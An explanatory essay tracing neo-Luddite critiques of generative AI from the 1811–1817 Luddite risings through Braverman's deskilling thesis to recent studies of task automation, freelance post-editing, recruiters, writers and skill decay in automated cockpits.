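# Neo-Luddite critiques of generative AI: deskilling, dependence and the quality of AI-generated content

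## Who the Luddites were and what critics of generative AI take from them

Neo-Luddite critics of technology ask whom a machine serves and hold that people may refuse it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, much of their criticism has been about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The critics say that these systems take skill out of work and weaken thinking, that people and organisations come to depend on them, and that they fill public spaces with poor content. The name comes from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in disputes over wages, skill and quality. Historians' accounts of the Luddites differ from the everyday use of the word for somebody who fears new gadgets or cannot work them. Today's critics rely on these accounts, but sometimes claim more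 than the accounts support.

### The risings

The Luddites took their name from a man who probably never existed. The historian Randall (2006) retells the legend in *Engines of Mischief*. Ned Ludd, an apprentice knitter, was told to "square his needles" (adjust his frame) and responded by flattening its mechanism with a hammer. Workers in three regions signed his name to threatening letters, though their grievances differed by region.

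The Luddites were all living through the same economic slump. Britain was blockading the European ports that France controlled, the United States had closed its own ports to British ships in response, and two bad harvests had pushed up the price of food. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, a collection of their letters and songs, holds that machines were not the main threat to these workers but were the target they could reach.

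In Nottinghamshire the quarrel was mostly about pay and the customs of the trade. Merchants called hosiers paid stockingers, or framework knitters, by the piece to make stockings in village workshops. Most stockingers rented their knitting frames and owed the weekly rent whether or not they had work. By 1811 hosiers were cutting piece rates, and people from outside the trade had bought up frames to let, which brought in more workers. Early that year knitters in the village of Arnold pulled the jack-wires out of offending frames, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold smashed fifty frames. The hosiers met two weeks later and recommended a return to the old rates. The peace held through the summer, but the attacks resumed in the autumn and spread. Attackers destroyed about a thousand machines between March 1811 and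 February 1812, according to the history site The Victorian Web.

The Luddites were selective about what they broke. At Bulwell in November 1811, after one of them was shot dead, they forced their way into a hosier's house and smashed his wide frames and furniture but left his standard frames intact. The magistrate Robert Baker wrote in February 1812, in a letter included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, that resentment of underpaying hosiers had been the "leading feature" throughout and that the breakers seldom touched other property. Their choices were not always sound or fair, however. A reward poster in the same collection concerns George Ball, a knitter who lost five frames that were all working at the full price, and Randall records attacks on frames that women worked.

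Croppers in Yorkshire objected to the shearing frame itself. They finished woollen cloth by shearing off its nap with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The frame needed far less skill and, by Binfield's account, did the job less well. From February 1812, croppers broke these frames in small workshops around Huddersfield. In April, soldiers beat off an attack on the fortified mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died of their wounds. Later that month, other Luddites shot dead the mill owner William Horsfall. Luddites in Lancashire and Cheshire targeted the steam-powered loom. Crowds attacked weaving factories during food riots, and on 24 April they burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms.

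The usual defence of the Luddites, that they objected only to particular uses of machinery, fits Nottinghamshire much better than the north, where any use of the shearing frame would have ended the croppers' trade. Still, the croppers did not oppose all equipment. At Honley they smashed James Brook's new shearing frame but left his hand shears alone.

The knitters also appealed to Parliament. In the spring of 1812 they gathered more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill against frauds in their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it in July. By then an Act of March 1812, which Lord Byron opposed, had made frame-breaking a capital crime; it had already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to the colonies. The government also sent troops to the disturbed counties, and Randall cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000, including militia. After a special court sat at York in January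 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Scattered attacks continued in the Midlands, and James Towle was hanged in November 1816 over a raid that wrecked 54 lace machines. The factory's owner then moved production to Devon, the University of Nottingham notes. Repression helped end the risings, but Binfield also points to the lifting of the trade restrictions, cheaper food and some concessions on wages and the use of machines.

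### The complaint about cut-ups

One Nottinghamshire grievance bears directly on AI-generated content because it concerned the product as well as the pay. Knitters made a proper stocking, called "full-wrought" or "fully fashioned", in one piece and to shape. Some hosiers instead had workers with little training knit broad flat sheets on wide frames. Workers then cut stocking shapes out of the sheets and sewed them up at the back. These "cut-ups" took less time and skill, so hosiers paid less for them, as the heritage site Knitting Together explains. Knitters didn't object to the wide frame itself, which they had long used to make pantaloons without dispute.

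Randall quotes a local newspaper, the *Nottingham Review*, which explained in December 1811 that the breakers had nothing against the construction of the frames. They objected to goods that were "of little worth" and "deceptive to the eye". The deception also hurt those who made good stockings, because if buyers could not tell a cut-up from a full-wrought stocking, the cut-up would sell beside it for less. Baker's letter describes how hosiers who paid the higher rates were similarly undersold in London, and how the new arrangements that followed "soured the whole body of workmen". Customers who had bought a few bad Nottingham stockings might also distrust all of them, including those of knitters who had never made a cut-up.

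The knitters believed that a charter from Charles II permitted only full-wrought hose and allowed the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles", so they saw themselves as enforcing a legal standard.

The Luddites had a personal stake in their complaint about quality. Wide frames let women and apprentices do the work, and a rule that kept quality up would also have kept them out. A present-day illustrator who calls AI images shoddy while fearing for her fees is in much the same position. Her motive is a reason to check her claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

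In a handbill of March 1812, a defender of machinery who signed himself "An Old Weaver" told Manchester's workers that cheap goods sell more widely, that four times as many spinners and weavers had work as before machines came in, and that the few who lost had no right to complain when everybody else gained. Defenders of AI still argue this way, and critics still reply by pointing to what later happened to handloom weavers' wages.

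### An insult, and the people who took it back

The Luddites were defeated and had little say in what their name came to mean. According to Randall, the picture of them as blindly hostile to machines comes from the industrial triumphalism of the Victorians. According to Books & Culture, the name remained on the fringes of common usage for 180 years as a term for irrational and violent fear of machinery.

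In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, claimed the Luddite name for herself in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), now online at The Anarchist Library. She had just finished a book about people whom pesticides, asbestos, radiation or contraceptive devices had made ill. Neo-Luddites, she wrote, are "not anti-technology". They oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, and they hold that all technology is political because its makers shape it to serve particular interests. Her programme is hard to reconcile with the claim that neo-Luddites are not against technology, since it called for dismantling nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering and electromagnetic technologies, as well as television and computers.

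The writer Kirkpatrick Sale made the neo-Luddite movement famous. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* describes how he took a sledgehammer to a computer on stage in January 1995. He published a history of the Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, the same year. Sale told the interviewer Chepesiuk that a neo-Luddite sees technology as "the principal threat to a sane society". This objection is much broader than that of a stockinger who was content with the wide frame as long as it made pantaloons. Binfield recommends Sale's book only "cautiously", because Sale turned Luddism into a general resistance to technology.

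People also continued to use "Luddite" as an insult. *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) observed that many people opened even mild criticism with "I'm no Luddite, but", and argued that the label shut thoughtful sceptics out of policy debates. According to Fortune (2023), warnings about AI earned Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking a joint nomination for a "Luddite Award" in 2015. In a graduation speech in May 2026, the US senator Chris Murphy attacked technology companies' worship of efficiency but assured the students that he was no Luddite, according to Salon.

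Three authors in the 2020s returned to the original Luddite workers rather than to Sale. Gavin Mueller argued in *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) that Luddism was a revolt against the social order that the machines served, not "a simple technophobia". The journalist Brian Merchant retold the uprisings in *Blood in the Machine* (2023) as a fight over who controls work. Jathan Sadowski, in *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), wants critics to combine the mechanic's knowledge of how a machine works with the Luddite's knowledge of why somebody built it and when to take it apart.

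The critics' history of the Luddites is weak in places. Merchant told NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that the cloth workers had "a lot of autonomy", and in 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine* he described people who often worked at home for about 30 hours a week and took breaks in their gardens, though he acknowledged that conditions varied a lot. This description is too favourable for the stockingers of 1811. Randall finds that they liked to think of themselves as artisans but struggled to keep any real independence while paying weekly rent on frames that belonged to someone else. Binfield objects to any use of the word "Luddite" outside its own time, writing that it shows ignorance of how particular the conditions of that time were.

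### What today's critics argue

Critics who use Luddite arguments against generative AI have different aims. Some care mainly about workers' power, others about thought and craft, and a small group rejects industrial technology itself. Several writers belong to more than one group.

Mueller, Merchant and Sadowski are among the critics who start from power, and for them the main question about any machine is who decides on its use. On this view, an employer can use AI to shift income and control away from staff even when it does the work worse than they did, because it only has to be good enough to give the employer leverage in bargaining. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "AI" as a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, call language models "synthetic text extruding machines", and expect the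 hype to make jobs worse more often than it abolishes them. In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan extends the critique to welfare offices, police forces and border agencies. He argues that statistical sorting suits institutions that ration help and manage suspicion, so it strengthens their harshest practices, and that codes of ethics will not fix this. He wants councils of workers and affected people to decide instead.

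These critics' favorite example is the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike, which a writer in The Nation calls prescient. The resulting contract allows AI, but studios may not replace writers with it or make them use it, and writers who choose to use it get the standard rate. This is close to what the stockingers asked for, which was that machines be used on terms the trade had agreed.

Critics who start from thought and craft would object to AI even on those terms. A 2025 editorial in the literary magazine *n+1*, also available from Truthdig as *Large Language Muddle*, argues that a language model recombines what people have already written, so its fluency comes from their uncredited labour. It calls the output waste, "a single-use plastic of the mind", that takes a great deal of money, water and power to make. It holds that real thinking works by association and surprise, and that people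 who hand it over give up what made the writing worth doing. It also criticises essays by writers who try ChatGPT, are unsettled by it, and then console themselves that only humans can fail and doubt. It wants editors and teachers to reject AI work and make using AI embarrassing.

The editors predicted that improvement in the models, which they thought was already slowing, would stall, but the models have kept improving through 2026. The editors' plan asks readers to learn to tell human prose from machine prose, which they concede gets harder as the systems improve. The claim about what happens to a person who stops writing does not depend on the forecast.

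The main texts of the current that rejects industrial technology altogether date from the 1990s, before generative AI. Its adherents argue that technologies form a system built on a worldview that prizes efficiency and control, so removing or regulating single items leaves the cause in place. On this view, a language model under workers' control would still be a mistake. Glendinning makes the same argument about pesticides and nuclear weapons. Sale, in the text preserved by The Anarchist Library as *The Neo-Luddites*, describes a spectrum from single-issue campaigners to saboteurs of logging and dam projects. The current also includes Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 and published a long manifesto against industrial society. Opponents of neo-Luddism often bring him up, but his programme is unrelated to demands such as contract terms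 for screenwriters.

Critics differ over whether to accept the name, and the split does not follow these lines. Sale took it gladly, and so do Merchant and Sadowski. The *n+1* editors call it "the L-word", admit that it is uncool, and defend it. Stening (2026) reports in *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* that a group of young New Yorkers calls itself the Luddite Club. Students elsewhere have founded similar clubs. Others, like Murphy, make a recognisably Luddite argument about whom technology serves but reject the word in the same speech.

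### The three claims, and three things people call deskilling

Each of the critics' main claims is a claim about cause and effect, and each has a version strong enough to be worth testing.

The deskilling claim starts with an employer who divides a skilled job, uses a model for the parts that need judgement and keeps a lower-paid worker to correct its output. Outside the workplace, people also lose skills through cognitive offloading, which means using a tool for a mental task instead of doing it in one's head, because they practise less. Nobody notices the loss until they are tested without AI, because the work they produce with it still looks fine, and by then fewer people can catch its mistakes.

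Dependence means reliance on AI that has become costly or hard to reverse. It can arise even when every decision is sensible. For example, a firm might save money with AI this year, not replace the staff who leave, and find three years later that it can't do the work without the system or negotiate the price with the supplier. Stockingers were in a similar position because they could not knit without the frame and could not stop paying for it.

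Critics' complaint about AI-generated content resembles the Luddites' complaint about cut-ups, cheap stockings sewn from cut pieces of knitted fabric. Slop, the current word for low-quality material produced in bulk with AI, costs almost nothing to make, but readers must spend time finding out that it is worthless. As long as buyers and readers cannot easily tell the difference, slop undersells careful work and reduces trust in all content. This argument holds even if AI text is no worse on average than human text, provided the bad part is cheap, plentiful and hard to spot. Critics also worry about homogenisation, the growing similarity of works or ideas to one another, and model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models.

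The word "deskilling" causes confusion because people use it for three different things. Job deskilling means that a job comes to need less skill, whatever the worker can do. Skill decay means that a person loses a skill through lack of practice. Failed skill formation means that a newcomer never gains the skill at all. When a translation agency switches to correcting machine drafts and cuts its senior translator's rate, her job needs less skill, but she may still translate as well as ever. If she translates worse after five years of correcting drafts, her skill has decayed. A graduate who joins the agency and only ever corrects drafts may never learn to translate, which is failed skill formation.

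The deskilling of jobs, the decay of workers' skills and the failure of newcomers to develop skills can occur separately, and each requires different evidence. Pay and job requirements can show that a job has lost skill, but they don't measure workers' abilities. To show decay, a researcher has to test the same people without AI before and after they start using it. To show that skill formation has failed, a researcher has to compare newcomers who trained with AI against newcomers who trained without it. The remedies also differ. For example, a union contract can protect a senior translator's rate without improving a graduate's training.

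Even careful writers mix the meanings of "deskilling". In a newsletter of the National Education Policy Center (2026), the education researchers Logan, Nichols and Garcia describe the Luddites as artisans who resisted the use of machines to "de-skill labor", and see parallels in the AI tools now entering schools. The parallel holds for a teacher whose lesson planning is handed to a chatbot. Her pupils don't yet have a trade to lose, but the tool may keep them from learning one.

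## How automation can take the skill out of a job

Deskilling usually starts when an employer divides a job into tasks and finds that only some of them need training. A machine or a few specialists take over those tasks, and the employer hires lower-paid workers for the rest. These workers have less bargaining power because many others could do the same work after a short training. Skill and pay don't always fall together. A union can keep pay up for a job that has become easy, and an employer can cut pay for a job that is still hard.

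### From Babbage's pins to Braverman's machinists

In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the mathematician Charles Babbage showed how dividing up work saves an employer money. Adam Smith had already explained that people who repeat one operation get faster at it. Babbage added that the employer can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. His example was a pin factory, where ten people turned wire into a pound of pins in a total of about seven and a half hours of labour. Their wages ranged from 4½ pence a day for a boy to six shillings (72 pence) for the man who whitened the pins, and the labour for the pound cost about 13 pence. If the whitener did every step at the same speed, it would cost about 46 pence, because the owner would be paying a whitener's wage even for putting on heads.

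Nobody in this example works any faster. This matters for the argument about AI because it shows that splitting a job can be profitable even when output doesn't increase.

Karl Marx used Babbage's analysis in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) and asked what the saving did to workers. Marx argued that a craftsman who performed one operation all his life became very good at it and unfit for anything else, but the employer still depended on his skill. Machinery ended this dependence because the skill of handling the tool passed into the machine, which the worker now tended. Marx also thought that employers valued machines as weapons against strikes. He was less sympathetic to the Luddites than today's critics are, since he held that workers needed time to learn to attack the way capital used machines rather than the machines themselves.

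Harry Braverman, a coppersmith who became a publisher, applied the argument to the twentieth century in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). His main target was the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed workers' movements and called his system "scientific management". In Braverman's reading, Taylor wanted managers first to collect workers' knowledge of their jobs, then to move all planning into an office, and finally to use that knowledge to dictate each step of the work. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.

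The numerically controlled machine tool was one of Braverman's best examples of deskilling. A machinist used to read the drawing, choose the cuts and guide the tool. With numerical control, a programmer in an office encoded the cuts on a tape, and an operator loaded the metal and watched. Braverman pointed out that the technology did not require this division of work, since machinists could have learned to write the programs. Employers preferred to separate the two jobs because operators cost less and were easier to replace. He saw the same thing happening to office clerks. Critics who say that AI turns writers into correctors of machine drafts are making Braverman's argument, with a language model in place of the programmer.

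### Objections to Braverman

Many sociologists and economists replied that work as a whole had become more skilled. Professional, technical and managerial jobs grew as a share of employment through the twentieth century. A machinist's job can lose skill while the economy adds programmers and engineers, so the average skill level can rise even if Braverman was right about every job he described. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American studies in 1983 and found little net change in skill.

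Braverman anticipated part of this objection. He argued that longer schooling measures what workers bring to a job and is weak evidence of what the job requires. He also distrusted official skill categories. American statisticians counted machine operators as "semi-skilled" even if they learned the work in a few weeks, and counted farmhands who had mastered a dozen tasks as unskilled. When people moved from farms to factories, the statistics therefore showed a rise in skill. These are good reasons to distrust the usual measures, but they don't establish that skill declined, and Braverman had no economy-wide measure of his own.

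Other critics thought Braverman made workers too passive and managers too competent. Andrew Friedman argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that employers often leave skilled staff some discretion because they need their goodwill and strict control provokes resistance. The historian David Noble, who shared much of Braverman's outlook, studied numerical control in *Forces of Production* (1984) and found that managers still needed experienced machinists. The programs contained mistakes and tools wore down, so operators had to catch problems before they ruined an expensive part. Some operators also learned to alter the programs. Managers had wanted to remove the skill from the job, but it still required different, less visible skills, which they often did not pay for.

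### The handloom weavers

When the "Old Weaver" wrote his 1812 handbill promising that machines would bring more work, handloom weavers' wages were collapsing. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compiles the surviving figures for cotton. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence, while factory pay was still about 120. Adjusted for prices, weavers' wages more than halved over those fourteen years on any of the standard indices. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

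Weavers lost control of their work as well as income. At home they had decided when and how hard to work. Acemoglu and Johnson describe how factory owners replaced experienced men at the loom with women and children, who were less skilled, cheaper to employ and easier to discipline. Owners in the same district agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighbour's mill. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and few of them could vote.

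The case supports the claim about bargaining power better than the claim about skill. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves note that handloom weaving was easy to learn and generally needed little expertise. It had drawn in thousands of people, including spinners who had lost their work to machines. The number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, even as their pay collapsed. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and about 11,000 people wove in factories, so most of the machines arrived after the steepest fall in weavers' pay. Crowding probably explains much of the early fall. Power looms then kept pay from recovering. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

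Wages did eventually rise, as defenders of machinery can point out. But Acemoglu and Johnson find no clear rise in real wages across the economy until the 1830s. They date widely shared gains to after about 1850, when a weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been in his seventies. By then, railways and heavy industry had created new kinds of work, and workers were gaining unions and votes.

### The "Expertise" model

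Pay rose in many occupations whose tasks computers took over, though it should have fallen in all of them if automation always worked as Braverman described. The MIT economists Autor and Thompson (2025) explain this in *Expertise* by looking at which tasks computers take over as well as how many.

The model's two main assumptions are that a worker can do any task at or below her own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines do not. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, less expert people can do what remains, more of them enter the occupation, and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks instead, workers spend their days on the hard ones, fewer people are expert enough to do the job, and pay rises.

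A translator who drafts and then checks her drafts can end up in either position. Suppose that she needs 40 hours for a long document, 30 to draft it and 10 to check it, and that the fee is $1,600, or $40 an hour. A translation system then takes over the drafting. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Appliance manual | Commercial contract |
|---|---|---|
| Her work before | 40 hours for $1,600 | 40 hours for $1,600 |
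| What remains | 10 hours of looking for missing lines and wrong numbers | 10 hours of deciding whether each clause has the same legal force in both countries |
| Who can do it | Anybody who reads both languages fairly well | A few people who know both legal systems |
| New fee | $200 | $800 |
| New hourly pay | $20 | $80 |

Drafting was the expert task in translating the manual. Once software does it, the translator competes with people who could never have written the translation, and they bid the fee down. For the contract, drafting was the easier part, and few others can do the checking that remains, so the fee falls only by half. The translator now finishes four contracts in the time one used to take, which doubles her hourly pay. Colleagues who drafted quickly but checked badly drop out, and there may be fewer jobs because each translator handles more contracts. The result also depends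 on which task the software does. If it checked the manual and left her the drafting, her work on manuals would become more expert.

Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated how expert each task was by the words in its description, assuming that specialised work is described in words that are rare in general but typical of one field. In occupations that lost expert tasks, wages fell relative to the average and employment rose. The reverse happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks.

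Computers took over routine work from both bookkeeping and inventory clerks, but with different effects on the skill each job required. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost mostly basic record-keeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost the tasks that had needed training and kept the counting and weighing. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour over the same period, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

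This is good evidence that automation does not push skill in the same direction everywhere, and it reconciles Braverman with many of his critics, who were often looking at different occupations. But the study follows occupations, whose workers change over time. An accounting clerk who lost her job in 1995 is not counted in the higher average for 2018, so part of the rise may reflect the departure of the lowest-paid workers. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of clerks may have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, rather than because fewer people qualified.

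The assumption that tasks stay bundled is more doubtful for AI. Babbage's employer saved money by unbundling them. If an agency can send the hard clauses of a contract to a lawyer and the rest to a cheap proofreader, the contract translator loses her job instead of moving up to expert checking. The model's more optimistic half therefore depends on employers keeping tasks bundled, even though they have a reason to separate them.

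Deskilling also benefits some people. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when a machine takes an occupation's most complex tasks, the work becomes "accessible to a greater number of workers". For somebody who could never have qualified as a translator, a job correcting manuals may be a step up. The wide frames of Nottinghamshire similarly opened knitting work to women and apprentices, which established knitters resented. According to MIT lecture slides (2026) on an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks, productivity rises whichever tasks are automated, so pay may hold steady even if the expert tasks are lost.

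### Which tasks people give to AI

On this model, the effect of generative AI depends on whether it takes over the harder or the easier parts of jobs. Anthropic (2026) estimated this in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its AI model, Claude. The researchers started from O*NET, an American government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. O*NET doesn't give the education each task needs, so they trained a statistical model to predict it from the task's wording. They then identified the tasks that appeared in a sample of Claude conversations from November 2025.

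Tasks across the economy needed an average of 13.2 years of schooling by this measure, and the tasks that people brought to Claude needed 14.4. The researchers then calculated how each occupation would change without the tasks seen in Claude conversations, and the net effect was deskilling. Technical writers would lose work such as analysing developments in a field to decide what needs revising (18.7 years) and keep work such as drawing sketches (13.6 years). Travel agents would no longer plan tours but would still print tickets and take payments. Several teaching jobs would lose research, grading and advising.

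In other jobs, automation would remove the less skilled tasks. Real estate managers, for example, would no longer keep records or do routine rent reviews, but they would still negotiate loans, deal with architects and meet with boards. Anthropic notes that if schooling is used as a measure of expertise, Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower wages and more jobs for technical writers and travel agents, and higher wages and fewer jobs for real estate managers.

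The estimate describes what would happen if certain tasks disappeared, which nobody has observed. In just over half of the conversations in the sample, people were learning, getting feedback or working through a task with Claude rather than handing it over. A technical writer who discusses a revision with a chatbot, for example, is still revising. Years of schooling are also a poor measure of skill, as Braverman complained fifty years ago. Anthropic's own example is connecting wires to circuit breakers, an electrician's task that takes expertise but little schooling.

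The researchers also suggest that experts might become more valuable as judges of Claude's work, because Claude does worst on the most complex tasks. But the gap was small even in November 2025, when Claude succeeded at 70% of the tasks that needed less than a high-school education and 66% of the college-level ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this argument is probably weaker now.

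In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) did not repeat the calculation but still found a tilt towards educated, well-paid work. American workers who do the tasks seen on Claude's consumer service earned an average of $47.90 an hour, down from $49.30 three months earlier. The average fell mostly because more people asked simple questions about things like sport and weather, and because programmers moved their work to another Anthropic service.

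### From producing to validating

The clearest account of Braverman's mechanism in generative AI concerns freelancers. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients who once hired a freelancer to write something now generate it themselves, dislike the result, and hire the freelancer to fix it for less money. Content writers spend their hours removing machine errors. Clients think almost anybody can do this work, so they no longer pay extra for specialised skill.

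Even before ChatGPT, as machine translation improved, translation agencies moved translators from writing texts to "post-editing" machine drafts for less than their normal rate. Rajpal sees programming going the same way, with software writing the code and developers reviewing it. Staff engineers can learn from colleagues and employer-funded training, but freelancers learn mainly through paid work. Rajpal also expects this correction work to be temporary, because fewer people will be needed to do it as models make fewer mistakes. Someone who had spent years on corrections would then have lost their old skill without gaining a new one.

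But Rajpal also says that repairing a fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch. If so, post-editing is closer to the contract than to the manual in the example above, and under Autor and Thompson's model its pay should hold up. Clients may pay less for post-editing because they think correction is easy. Rajpal cites experiments in which people paid less for AI-assisted work even when its quality was the same. It may also be that many clients cannot tell a careful correction from a careless one, so careless correctors can undercut careful ones, much as cut-up stockings undersold full-wrought ones. In both cases, pay falls even though good work requires as much skill as before. A lower rate is therefore weak evidence that a job has been deskilled.

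Rajpal's single-author position paper relies on other people's studies and on interviews with freelancers that are not yet published. The platform studies it cites show that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings, and that top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, but they do not measure how much skill the remaining work takes. The paper's claim that repair work will disappear is a forecast.

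### Recruiters and writers

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. The recruiters generally insisted that they made the decisions and that AI handled minor tasks. But their detailed descriptions of their work showed that AI was often drafting the job requirements, writing the criteria for judging interviews and summarising what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect". A recruiter who uses this material to choose between candidates still makes the final decision, but has left much of the thinking behind it to AI.

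This resembles Braverman's separation of conception from execution, though unusually, the people affected had not noticed it. Some recruiters used AI because management had ordered them to, and others felt they had to because applicants were using it to write their applications. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues conclude that recruiters were losing expertise, the juniors most of all, although a few had picked up new skills.

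The evidence for this last conclusion is weak. Twenty-two recruiters who already used AI described their own work from memory, and the interviewers asked about deskilling in a way meant to make it easy to admit. Nobody tested the recruiters' judgement with and without the tools. The interviews are much more convincing evidence of which tasks had moved to the software, since recruiters could describe those without assessing themselves.

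Writers' attitudes toward AI may also affect what happens to their skills. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 people in the United States who write for a living, including journalists, marketers and technical writers. They asked how strongly each person saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator, and whether they put more or less effort into developing various skills than before they used it. Writers who saw AI as a rival reported more effort on every kind of skill. Those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction.

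Varanasi and colleagues write in their summary that collaboration leads to long-term skill deterioration, but their figures don't support this. Seeing AI as a collaborator had no significant link with overall effort on skills, and was associated with slightly more effort on cognitive skills such as analysis. Writers who scored high on both attitudes, the largest group, reported the most effort of all.

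Even the link with rivalry is modest, since attitudes, age, sex and education together accounted for less than 7% of the variation in effort. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it also cannot show whether feeling threatened makes people practise or whether people who practise a lot are quicker to see a rival. Nor does a worker's effort measure how much skill the job requires. A writer may work hard on her style in the evenings because her job no longer calls for any. The survey does lend some support to Braverman's critics, who said that workers respond to a threat to their skills rather than just accepting it.

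### Jobs that become more demanding

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes a different change among employers who use AI heavily. Based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, it reports that layoffs were few but hiring fell, and that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles around it. This fits Braverman's view that managers decide how labour is divided, but they can make jobs broader as well as narrower.

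Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents and by deciding what was worth reading. Hiring managers gave increasing weight to autonomy and judgement relative to technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan.

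This could be read as the upward half of the "Expertise" model, in which software takes the routine work and leaves people with the hard decisions. Braverman might have read it differently, since workers can certify their technical knowledge and take it to another employer, whereas managers largely decide what counts as "judgement". Wilmers and colleagues present the company as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy, but it is unusual because its staff were highly skilled before the agents arrived and it is using its own product to do the work. The company was also giving a smaller share of its technical openings to juniors, so the more demanding jobs went mainly to people who had learned the work elsewhere.

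## Whether experts lose skills they stop practising

An expert who moves from doing a job to supervising a machine that does it can keep her title and pay while her skill fades. Few studies of this decline have tested experts without the machine both before and after they came to rely on it.

### The operator who has to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automated whatever they could in industrial plants and kept an operator to watch the system and take over if it failed. She pointed out that operators need practice in controlling the plant to be able to take over, but automation removes that practice.

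Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. After years of watching the plant instead of controlling it, a former expert may handle the controls like a beginner. He will also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

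Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that the reader once passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over lacks this knowledge even if he has lost no skill, so a clumsy takeover does not prove that skills have decayed.

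Watching a machine is poor practice for running it. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers rejected that idea. Ironically, she added, the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to intervene.

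### What pilots forget

Researchers have studied skill decay in pilots for longer than in most professions. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, calculating and picturing where the aircraft was. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit for flying by instruments is six months.

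Airline pilots fly regularly, but mostly with automation. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator and removed the automated systems in stages. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots what control inputs to make) switched off, yet the group still flew fairly well. During the arrival phase, the pilots strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases without these aids and 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. This result is milder than Bainbridge's account of manual control would suggest, perhaps because the pilots had learned the skill so thoroughly.

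The pilots did worse at the mental tasks. None of the 16 still practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer. Nearly all could tune to a beacon and fly to it, but they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on full autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew without aids. Those whose minds wandered less when the automation was on tended to do better at the mental tasks, so supervising attentively may preserve some skill.

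The study is good evidence of what experienced pilots could no longer do reliably. It is weaker evidence that automation was the cause, because it has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept flying by hand.

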